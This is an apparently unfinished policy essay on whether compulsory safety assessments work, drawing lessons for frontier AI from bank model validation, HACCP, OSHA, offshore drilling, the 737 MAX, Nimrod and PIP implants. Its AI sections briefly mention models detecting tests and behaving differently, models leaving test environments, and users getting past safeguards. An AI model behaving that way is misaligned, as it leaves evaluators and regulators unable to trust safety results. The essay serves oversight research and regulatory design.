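In 2011, two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also issued advice on how banks should manage their models, whatever their purpose. The advice, known as SR 11-7, recommended that banks keep a list of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough influence to get a model changed.

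SR 11-7 was guidance that no legislator had voted for, so a bank could not break the law just by departing from it. But in practice, banks had to follow it. Examiners visited large banks constantly and could write formal criticisms that managers had to answer, and banks complained that examiners treated the guidance as a list of requirements. RiskTemplate (2026), a website selling compliance documents, says that financial technology companies, insurers and asset managers also adopted it because nothing else was as concrete.

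In 2021 the banking regulators adopted a rule stating that all such guidance lacks the force of law and that examiners should not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Examiners could still object to unsafe practices and use guidance to illustrate safe ones. This left little difference between criticising a bank for ignoring SR 11-7 and criticising it for having unvalidated models.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and replaced it with shorter, more flexible principles, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said the new text "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", in a statement quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The regulators also withdrew related documents on credit scoring and money laundering, according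 to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Large banks will probably keep most of their validation teams, since bad models lose money, but a bank that wants to cut back now has less to fear from its examiner.

Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents. Banks have lost the old guidance for those systems and received nothing specific to replace it.

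### What carries over to AI

AI developers have an incentive much like the banks'. For example, if OpenAI finds that a model falls just short of its High threshold for cyber capability, it saves the time and cost of extra safeguards. Developers also choose many of the details of their tests, and these choices can together produce a low result even if none of them is dishonest. The banking studies suggest that the closest scrutiny should go to results just below a threshold and to companies under the most financial or competitive pressure.

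The biggest difference between banks' risk estimates and AI developers' is how easily mistakes can be discovered. A bank with 20,000 loans and an estimated default probability of 0.5% should see about 100 defaults a year. If it keeps seeing 200, even outside recessions, the estimate is too low. Suppose a developer puts the chance of its model contributing to a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, when the true figure is 1%. There would still be a 90% chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe, and few models stay in use nearly that long. Waiting for enough catastrophes to back-test the estimate would be unacceptable.

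Regulators can still check the parts of an AI risk assessment that produce frequent results, such as how often users get past a model's safeguards or a model leaves its test environment. Two independent teams can also run the same cyber test on the same model and compare results, much as Plosser and Santos compared several banks' estimates for one loan. With these checks, regulators would catch a developer that tested carelessly or reported selectively, but they would not learn how likely a model with a given score is to help someone shut down a hospital.

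AI companies would also be harder to compare than banks, because they define their own capability tiers, while a default probability means almost the same thing at every bank. A regulator would also need enough staff to do the checking. The European Central Bank's team was almost three times the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit, even though it was reviewing familiar kinds of models backed by years of loan data.

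Bank capital also gives some protection when the estimate is wrong. A bank that has underestimated its risks by a third still has most of its capital to absorb the losses. A developer's assessment often decides whether a model is released, and if that decision is wrong, there may be no comparable reserve. The EU code's safety margins serve a similar purpose, but developers set them themselves. A regulator that wanted to impose a minimum, like the output floor, would first need an agreed scale.

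## Did compulsory hazard analysis make products and workplaces safer?

Banks could save capital by underestimating their risks. A food company that has to analyse its own hazards has a similar incentive to understate them, because it must pay to control every hazard it lists. But contaminated food often makes people ill within days, and doctors report some of those illnesses, so researchers have had a better chance of finding out whether the analysis protects people.

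Food rules of this kind are the best-studied example of management-based regulation, the approach behind the EU's duties for frontier AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrasted it with two older approaches, where the regulator prescribes either a technology, such as a type of pasteuriser, or a result, such as a maximum number of bacteria. They argued that compulsory planning makes most sense where companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and where results are expensive to measure. But they also saw that these conditions make planning rules hard to enforce, because a regulator that doesn't know what a company should do will struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

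### From space food to apple juice

In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury made meals for NASA's astronauts. Testing enough of the finished food to be confident that the rest was safe would have used up most of each batch. So Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army to find the steps in production where something could go wrong, and checked those instead. This method became known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Codex, the international food standards body, published voluntary guidance on it in 1993. US regulators then issued compulsory rules for seafood in 1995, meat and poultry in 1996, and juice in 2001, as Food Safety Magazine recounts.

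The juice rule followed an outbreak in October 1996, when unpasteurised apple juice containing the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 made about 70 people ill and killed a child. HACCP has seven principles, and an apple juice maker might apply them like this:

| Principle | What the juice maker does |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Lists what could make the juice dangerous, such as *E. coli* from animal droppings on fallen apples, a toxin from mouldy fruit, or broken glass |
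| Find the critical control points | Picks the steps that can remove each hazard, such as heating for bacteria and sorting for mould |
| Set critical limits | Decides to heat all juice to at least 71°C for six seconds |
| Monitor | Records the temperature continuously |
| Correct failures | Holds back any underheated juice, heats it again and repairs the fault |
| Verify | Checks the thermometer's accuracy and reviews the logs |
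| Keep records | Stores the plan and logs for inspectors |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the most important limit itself, requiring companies to reduce the most resistant harmful microbe in their juice by a factor of 100,000. If untreated juice contained ten dangerous bacteria per litre, only about one litre in 10,000 would contain any after treatment. Companies could choose how to achieve this reduction, but they couldn't settle for a smaller one. Under ISO/IEC 42001 or a frontier safety framework, a company can decide for itself how much risk reduction is enough.

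The monitoring is also simple. PolicyRisk's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Juice Safety Paperwork* reports the FDA's estimate that juice companies spend 211,700 hours a year making about 21 million monitoring records, or 36 seconds per record. An inspector can compare each record with the limit in even less time.

### Fewer illnesses from juice

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the FDA's juice HACCP rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They used federal data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change in a group that it doesn't. This helps to separate the rule's effect from general trends, such as better hygiene or reporting.

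That was far below the government's forecast that the rule would prevent at least 6,000 illnesses a year (FDA, 2001). Some of the gap may come from differences in counting, since most people with food poisoning never appear in official records. Bovay (2022), in *Food safety, reputation, and regulation*, points out that the totals are imprecise. The best estimate of illnesses that Americans catch from food at home is 48 million a year, but the plausible range is 26 million to 74 million.

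Minor and Parrett concluded that the benefits still compared well with the costs. The FDA had put the recurring cost at $23 million a year, or $45,000 to $50,000 for each illness prevented. *E. coli* O157:H7 can destroy a child's kidneys, so preventing an infection is worth much more than preventing an upset stomach.

It is less certain that hazard analysis deserves the credit. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account, says that the solution was pasteurisation and that the FDA imposed HACCP on all juices when only apple and orange juice were causing problems. According to Just Food, even the food processors' trade association wanted the FDA to require pasteurisation or an equivalent directly, and thought this would work better than HACCP alone. The juice rule is therefore good evidence for hazard analysis combined with a strict, measurable standard, but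 it can't show what the analysis would have achieved if companies had set their own limits.

### Mixed results for meat

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) also combined HACCP with limits on bacteria. It tested meat for *Salmonella* before and after its rule took effect and found reductions of roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that the comparison had no control group. Meat plants were also changing for other reasons, including pressure from restaurant chains after hamburgers killed four children in 1993.

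The effect on people's health is less clear. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But in 2011 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that *Salmonella* infections had not declined in 15 years, although *E. coli* O157 infections had nearly halved. *Salmonella* also reaches people through eggs, vegetables and pets, so the meat rule may have prevented some infections without changing the total much.

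Many companies didn't do the analysis properly. When USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. The 47 were less than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical. USDA had staff in every plant every day, so too few visits can't explain the failures. Its inspectors knew how to inspect carcasses by sight and smell and could check whether a plant followed its plan, but few had the training to judge whether the plan was sound. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plants' plans.

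The FDA visited seafood processors about once a year. In around half of those visits, the production line it had come to inspect wasn't running, so inspectors could check only the paperwork. Three years after the seafood hazard analysis rule took effect, most processors still had plans that violated it.

A federal appeals court also weakened the limits on bacteria. It ruled in *Supreme Beef v. USDA* (2001) that USDA couldn't close a plant just because its ground beef failed the *Salmonella* standard, since the bacteria might have arrived with the meat the plant bought. USDA later published its test results. Research that Bovay reviews found that chicken plants' results improved afterward, presumably because managers worried more about customers seeing a bad score than about inspectors recording it.

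Compliance was expensive, especially for small companies. *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004) estimated that the industry spent about $380 million a year on compliance between 1996 and 2000, plus $570 million in long-term investments. USDA had expected costs of $2.2 billion over 20 years. A small plant needs much the same plan as a large one but has less meat to spread the cost over, and economists found signs that the smallest slaughterhouses became more likely to close during the phase-in. Such closures could raise the average safety of plants even if no individual plant became safer.

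### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

Laws on industrial pollution offer a better test of planning by itself. In the 1990s, 14 states required factories that used toxic chemicals to study their processes and plan how to reduce the risks. Massachusetts didn't require companies to carry out their plans, and kept the plans confidential. If planning changed anything there, it was probably because managers found improvements they wanted to make without being required to.

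Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in the states that adopted these laws with changes elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than they otherwise would have, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. But the effect was detectable for only about six years. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or managers may have begun copying the previous plan.

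Comparing states in this way is much better than looking at one state's trend. Massachusetts credited its law with helping to cut toxic releases by 87% during the 1990s, but several neighbouring states without such laws also reduced releases by more than the national average.

The factories reported their own releases, however, and only for chemicals they used in large enough quantities. A plant whose use of a chemical fell just below the reporting threshold would seem to have stopped releasing it. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The same problem affects other states, but it would bias her comparison only if the planning laws led more plants to fall below the threshold.

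Other research suggests that it matters whether officials can check the figures. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, found that fees and penalties in these programmes affected only releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. The content of the plan matters too. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* found that the average project to reduce pollution at its source cut releases of the targeted chemicals by 9% to 16% in its first year. Switching raw materials and improving inventory control would both have looked reasonable in a plan, but switching materials had a large effect, while inventory control had none that the study could detect.

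Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that these strategies can help but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend on them. A 30% improvement that lasts six years is worth having, particularly from a law that requires only a plan, but its limited size and duration support their caution.

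### When OSHA adopted thousands of standards at once

HACCP rules make companies write their own plans, whereas the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began by giving legal force to standards that private organisations had already written. To protect workers quickly, Congress had given OSHA two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual public consultation. OSHA adopted more than 4,000 of them in May 1971, about a month after it opened.

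Many of the voluntary standards that OSHA made compulsory dealt with serious dangers such as unguarded machinery. Others regulated the shape of toilet seats or banned ice in drinking water, a precaution from the days when people cut ice from polluted ponds. Committees that write voluntary standards have little reason to remove such items, because readers can ignore whatever doesn't apply to them. Once the standards were compulsory, OSHA inspectors could cite employers for ignoring them, and the agency drew national ridicule. In 1978 it revoked 928 provisions that did little for safety.

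OSHA also had trouble enforcing provisions originally worded with "should". In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977), a federal appeal court refused to enforce a rule because OSHA had changed the original standard's "should" to "shall". The court held that OSHA could adopt a consensus standard unchanged or go through normal rulemaking, but couldn't make the text stricter without consultation. In *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel* (1978), another appeal court was less willing to treat "should" as a reason not to enforce a standard. OSHA revoked many of the remaining advisory provisions in 1984. A legislature that adopted HUDERIA or NIST's framework wholesale could expect the same argument over whether "should" is binding.

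*The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (Viscusi, 1979) found that OSHA had no significant effect on injury rates between 1972 and 1975. Inspections were rare and fines were low, which may explain the result better than the poor choice of standards does.

California later tried a management-based rule. Since 1991 it has required every employer to have a programme for finding and fixing hazards, training workers and investigating injuries. Mendeloff and colleagues (2012), in a RAND Corporation evaluation, found that injury rates fell by more than 20% over two years at businesses that inspectors had cited for failing to do these things. But only about 5% of inspections led to such citations. Much more often, inspectors cited a business only for having no written programme, and those citations had no detectable effect on injuries. Injury rates often fall after a bad year anyway,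 which could account for some of the 20% drop but wouldn't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of citation.

The evidence for inspections in general is stronger. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared workplaces that California had chosen at random for inspection with similar ones it hadn't chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the chosen workplaces relative to the others.

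### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, published Recommended Practice 75 in 1993. This voluntary standard described how offshore operators should analyse hazards, manage changes to equipment, train staff and investigate incidents. In 2009 the federal regulator proposed to make four of the standard's elements compulsory. BP and other companies objected that the voluntary programmes were already successful.

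In April 2010 an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. That October the regulator incorporated RP 75 by reference into a new rule on safety and environmental management systems. Under a companion rule on drilling, "should" in any incorporated document meant "must". The regulator dropped that provision after the industry complained that it would turn thousands of suggestions into legal duties. The Institute published a new edition of RP 75 in 2019, but for years the law still required the old one.

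Operators had to have their systems audited. The regulator's 2014 summary of the first round showed that most operators had set up the required programmes, but the audits were better evidence of whether documents existed than of whether the programmes prevented accidents. Revised rules then required an accredited outside auditor to lead each audit. The operator still hires the auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois.

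The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) describes how poorly suited the regulator's staff were to their new task. The regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they often visited several in a day, working through a checklist. Checklists are reasonable for finding a missing valve, but they are a poor way to judge whether a company understands its risks. British and Norwegian regulators had relatively large staffs for fewer than 500 facilities, and British officials spent days on a visit talking to workers and managers. American officials outsourced much of this work to the auditors, but they still needed enough expertise to judge whether the auditors were competent.

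Nobody has been able to show how much the offshore rule reduced the chance of another blowout. Such disasters are too rare for a before-and-after comparison, and the National Academies warn that reducing ordinary workplace injuries may do little about the causes of catastrophes. On the day Deepwater Horizon exploded, company executives were on board to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. In a further study in 2023, the National Academies judged that the industry had made uneven progress since the disaster.

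### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI and cite the juice and pollution studies as evidence that it can work. They argue that AI systems are too varied, and change too fast, for fixed rules. This is convincing for AI in general, which includes everything from film recommendations to cancer screening, but less so for frontier AI, where a handful of companies build similar models. Fast change is still a good reason to avoid prescribing technologies, but a regulator could require a specific result, as the FDA did for juice. Coglianese and Crum also warn that without audits, companies may just "go through the motions".

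The clearest successes involved hazards that people already understood. For example, the FDA knew which bacteria made juice dangerous and how heat killed them. Some AI hazards, such as criminals using a model to find security flaws, are fairly familiar, but loss of control over a model is much less so. *Known Unknowns*, Lytton's study of hazards that nobody can quantify, describes how regulators can end up either delaying or inventing a justification for a number when Congress demands a scientific safety threshold anyway. ACUS (2024), a report for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, also describes risk regulation as better suited to predictable, measurable harms than to the "unknown unknowns" of AI.

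Juice makers also had a control point they could measure. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer may be the safeguards that block requests for help with cyberattacks. A developer can count how often testers get past them, and a regulator could set a maximum. But unlike bacteria, attackers study safeguards and share ways around them, so a good score goes out of date much faster than a temperature limit does. A model may also detect a test and behave differently during it. Developers have no proven method, comparable to heating juice, that would make almost any model safe.

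Inspection should be easier in one respect, because there are few frontier developers. Even the EU AI Office's evaluation unit of 36 people has far more staff per company than the American offshore regulator had per facility. The meat inspectors' experience suggests that expertise will matter more than the number of inspectors. Officials must be able to check that somebody ran a cyber test and recognise when the test was too easy. California's officials can't test models themselves under SB 53, which puts them in a weaker position than FDA inspectors, who can check temperatures directly.

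Developers get frequent feedback on some AI failures, such as users getting past safeguards, so compulsory assessment could plausibly reduce them, much as it reduced illnesses from juice. For catastrophes, offshore drilling is the closer comparison. The crew of Deepwater Horizon had an excellent injury record until the well blew out. Similarly, a developer could block more harmful requests every month and still overlook the combination of failures that lets a model shut down a hospital.

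## When does a compulsory safety assessment become paperwork?

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft and the breast implants of the French company PIP all passed compulsory safety assessments. People then died in both aircraft, and thousands of women had to worry about what was inside their implants. Investigators and courts later examined the paperwork, and their findings show in some detail where each assessment went wrong.

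### How MCAS got its hazard rating

American law requires aircraft makers to show that equipment failures won't make an aeroplane unacceptably dangerous, but gives them some choice over how. The Federal Aviation Administration describes one acceptable method in an advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1A. ARP 4761, a voluntary document from the engineering society SAE International, gives detailed techniques for this kind of analysis. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, points out that the circular's process is not mandatory. A manufacturer that skips it has to demonstrate compliance in another way, such as ground or flight tests. In practice large manufacturers follow the circular, so it is a de facto obligation.

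The manufacturer lists the ways in which a function could fail and rates each failure by severity. The rating then determines how rare the failure has to be. These are the usual figures:

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, or less control over the aircraft | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with possible serious injuries | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
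| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it |

The Boeing 737 MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major". A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design that a single faulty sensor could set off.

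Boeing chose the lower rating because it assumed that pilots would notice the movement at once, pull back on the controls, and switch off the stabiliser motor if the problem continued. It tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. But it didn't simulate the faulty sensor, which in a real aircraft would also shake the captain's control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. When Boeing gave MCAS more power in 2016, pilots tried it in the simulator again, and the rating stayed the same.

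In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Another 157 died on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The assumption about pilots had some basis, since a different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely by switching off the motor, though only after several activations. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots, and that FAA guidance had let it assume a prompt and correct response but didn't say how to check that assumption.

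### Who was reviewing Boeing's work?

The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer's own employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, examined how this had worked for the 737 MAX in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS flight control system, and was too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft.

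The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) was harsher. It found that FAA guidance allowed pilots about four seconds to react, but that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Some employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew this, but nobody told the FAA. Boeing also had commercial reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training, so Boeing described it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

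The FAA's acting head defended delegation to senators in 2019, saying that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound, though it recommended improvements. The House committee replied, in effect, that the rules were flawed because an aircraft model that complied with them had crashed twice in five months.

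The low hazard rating given to MCAS reduced the amount of proof Boeing needed and gave the FAA less reason to look closely at the assumption behind the rating. An AI developer could get into the same position if its own cyber test put a model just below the threshold for outside review.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* traces the method's spread in Britain to a shift from detailed rules to making operators justify their own precautions. Offshore operators had to write safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. From September 2002, military aircraft needed them as well.

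The Nimrod had been flying since 1969. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the safety case, a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. On 2 September 2006, about 18 months after the safety case was finished, a Nimrod had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when fuel reached a hot pipe and caught fire. All 14 people on board were killed.

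The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. He found that BAE had deliberately not told its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team then classified the fire hazard as "tolerable" on inadequate grounds, and QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading its reports.

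Some of the errors were ones that a mechanic could have corrected in a few minutes. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of them:

- The safety case relied on a system for detecting and putting out fires in the part of the aircraft where the fire broke out, but there was no such system there.
- It assumed that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting, when crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
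- It called fuel leaks improbable and put the chance of a leaking coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 operational Nimrods were having about one such leak a fortnight.

Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base knew that the safety case existed. Its writers had also assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years, which left them only to document a conclusion they had already reached. A frontier developer whose earlier models have caused no disasters might approach its next assessment in much the same way.

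Haddon-Cave told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that safety cases were invaluable when people used them properly. But he also complained of "paper safety" and said that audits of military safety cases tended to look at the process instead of the substance. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash had already heard a similar complaint, that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

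### What PIP's certifier had to check

PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that it had no permission to use. European law required a private certifier, known as a notified body, to approve the quality system of any company making such implants. The manufacturer chose and paid the certifier. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010.

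Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what TÜV had been obliged to do. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017), the judges replied that a certifier had to inspect the premises, analyse the product's design file and make sure the manufacturer was following its approved quality system. It had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but it had to stay alert and take all the necessary steps if it came across evidence that a device might break the rules.

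The best evidence of the fraud was in records that TÜV had no duty to examine until it had some evidence of a problem. A manufacturer could therefore prevent that duty from arising by keeping a tidy factory and hiding its barrels of silicone before each visit.

The court also held that certification existed to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when they could claim compensation. French courts disagreed with one another, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) acknowledges. In 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence thought that TÜV should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made. The ruling covered more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In 2024, France's highest civil court held that a certifier could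 be liable for failing to make inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the facts, that might have exposed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

The EU has since required unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years. Its planned reform would largely abolish these audits, according to *Medizinprodukte*, an open letter from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies. The association's members earn money from audits, but the PIP case is a fairly strong argument for keeping the unannounced ones.

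### Policies as evidence of fair treatment

The theory of symbolic compliance is much older than AI companies' safety frameworks. Lauren Edelman developed it by studying American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but gave little detail about what employers had to do. Employers responded with equal opportunity policies, complaints procedures and special offices. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another until every respectable company was expected to have them. Some probably helped, but a company could adopt all of them and still have the same managers making the same decisions.

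Edelman also argued that judges who don't know what compliance should look like may accept what most companies already do. The companies then help to define the law that is supposed to control them, a process she called "legal endogeneity".

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's policies or procedures, treated them as relevant, and deferred to them. Judges deferred when they took the presence of policies or procedures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether these worked. Deference became significantly more common over the period. It was more likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the case depended on characteristics of the employer that a judge couldn't easily observe.

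The study measured how judges reasoned, so it can't show how often they reached the wrong result. Employers with good procedures may discriminate less, in which case a judge who counts the procedures in their favour will often be right. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) looked at what such measures achieved at 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did little to bring women and black employees into management. Making a person or committee responsible for progress worked better, and some measures worked better at federal contractors, whose compliance the government could review. Similar companies can therefore have some policies that are mostly for show and others that change who gets promoted.

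In AI law, the risk that assessment becomes paperwork is clearest where a statute rewards a company for having a programme. A judge applying the Texas defence will have to decide whether a company "substantially" followed NIST's framework. The judge will find it much easier to confirm that the company has a risk committee and a folder of assessments than to decide whether its cyber test was hard enough.

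Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other institutions. Auditors could rarely check all the work directly, so they checked each organisation's systems for controlling it, and organisations rearranged themselves to be easy to audit. Power thought the audited paperwork might stop reflecting the real work, or the real work might change to suit the audit. He also noticed that people usually demanded more auditing when an audit failed.

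TÜV's approval of PIP's quality system fits this description closely. But Power argued mostly from British examples and didn't measure how often audits fail or what would happen without them. An auditor who checks a sound control system may well learn more than one who inspects a few finished products, which is why Pillsbury moved away from testing finished food.

### Was compulsion the problem?

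There is a good case that these failures had little to do with the assessments being compulsory. Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus, the Ministry of Defence was cutting costs, and PIP was committing fraud. Reviewers in all three cases were too few, too trusting or too dependent on the company. A voluntary assessment would have faced the same pressures, probably with less review. The Nimrod's dangerous pipe had been there since about 1969, and nobody fixed it in the more than 30 years before a safety case became compulsory.

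Compulsory assessments also left records. The NTSB could work out which warnings Boeing had omitted from its simulator tests because Boeing had to write a hazard assessment. Haddon-Cave could trace how one fire hazard went from "open" to "tolerable" and name the people responsible. These records helped investigators, but only after the aircraft had crashed. The benefit was smaller in PIP's case, where the most revealing documents were ordinary purchase records that any company would keep.

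However, some of the harm came from the assessments' legal status. Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS because calling it new would have meant more certification work. The Nimrod's safety case gave officials a document to rely on, and a false statement that a fire system exists is arguably worse than no statement. On the whole, weak review looks like the better explanation for the Nimrod and PIP, while the 737 MAX shows both problems.

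Three disasters can't settle the question, since people study them because they went wrong. Many aircraft certified through the same process have flown safely for decades. Researchers would need to compare cases that differ in only one way.

One such comparison is between assessments by the same organisation that do and don't have legal consequences. The German banks happened to produce both kinds, and their risk estimates were too low only where that reduced the capital they had to hold, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. A regulator could look for the same pattern in AI by comparing the risk estimates a developer uses internally with the ones it files, or by checking whether its models' scores on cyber evaluations drop suspiciously once a threshold has legal consequences.

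Another comparison would vary the quality of review while keeping the legal duty the same. A regulator could randomly select some assessments for a thorough technical examination, with experts rerunning some of the tests, and give the rest an ordinary document check. If the closely examined companies found more dangers and changed more products before release, weak review would be much of the problem. If they only wrote longer and more careful reports, Edelman's theory would look stronger. Researchers would also want a group of companies under similar commercial pressure whose assessments were still voluntary, which will be harder to find in frontier AI as more states pass laws.

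## How have AI companies' risk assessments changed since the laws took effect?

The leading AI developers all came under the new laws at about the same time, so researchers can't compare them with similar unregulated companies. The best available comparison is between the developers' assessments before and after the laws. The EU's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Two studies describe what companies were doing before SB 53.

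### Scores from before the laws

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point only if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence that the answer was yes.

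The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against spies, and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models of their own. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because companies earned points for things they might have done anyway.

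Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frontier safety frameworks in late 2025, after the EU's duties had begun but before SB 53 applied. The median score was 18%. They found very little independent checking. Seven of the twelve companies got no points for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that weren't already on their lists. Some had weakened their commitments between versions without publishing a list of changes, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the revisions were sensible.

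If the laws are working as intended, some of these scores should now be rising. SB 53 makes large developers describe their internal governance and justify material changes to their frameworks, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to look for risks beyond the four it requires them to assess.

### Anthropic's two documents

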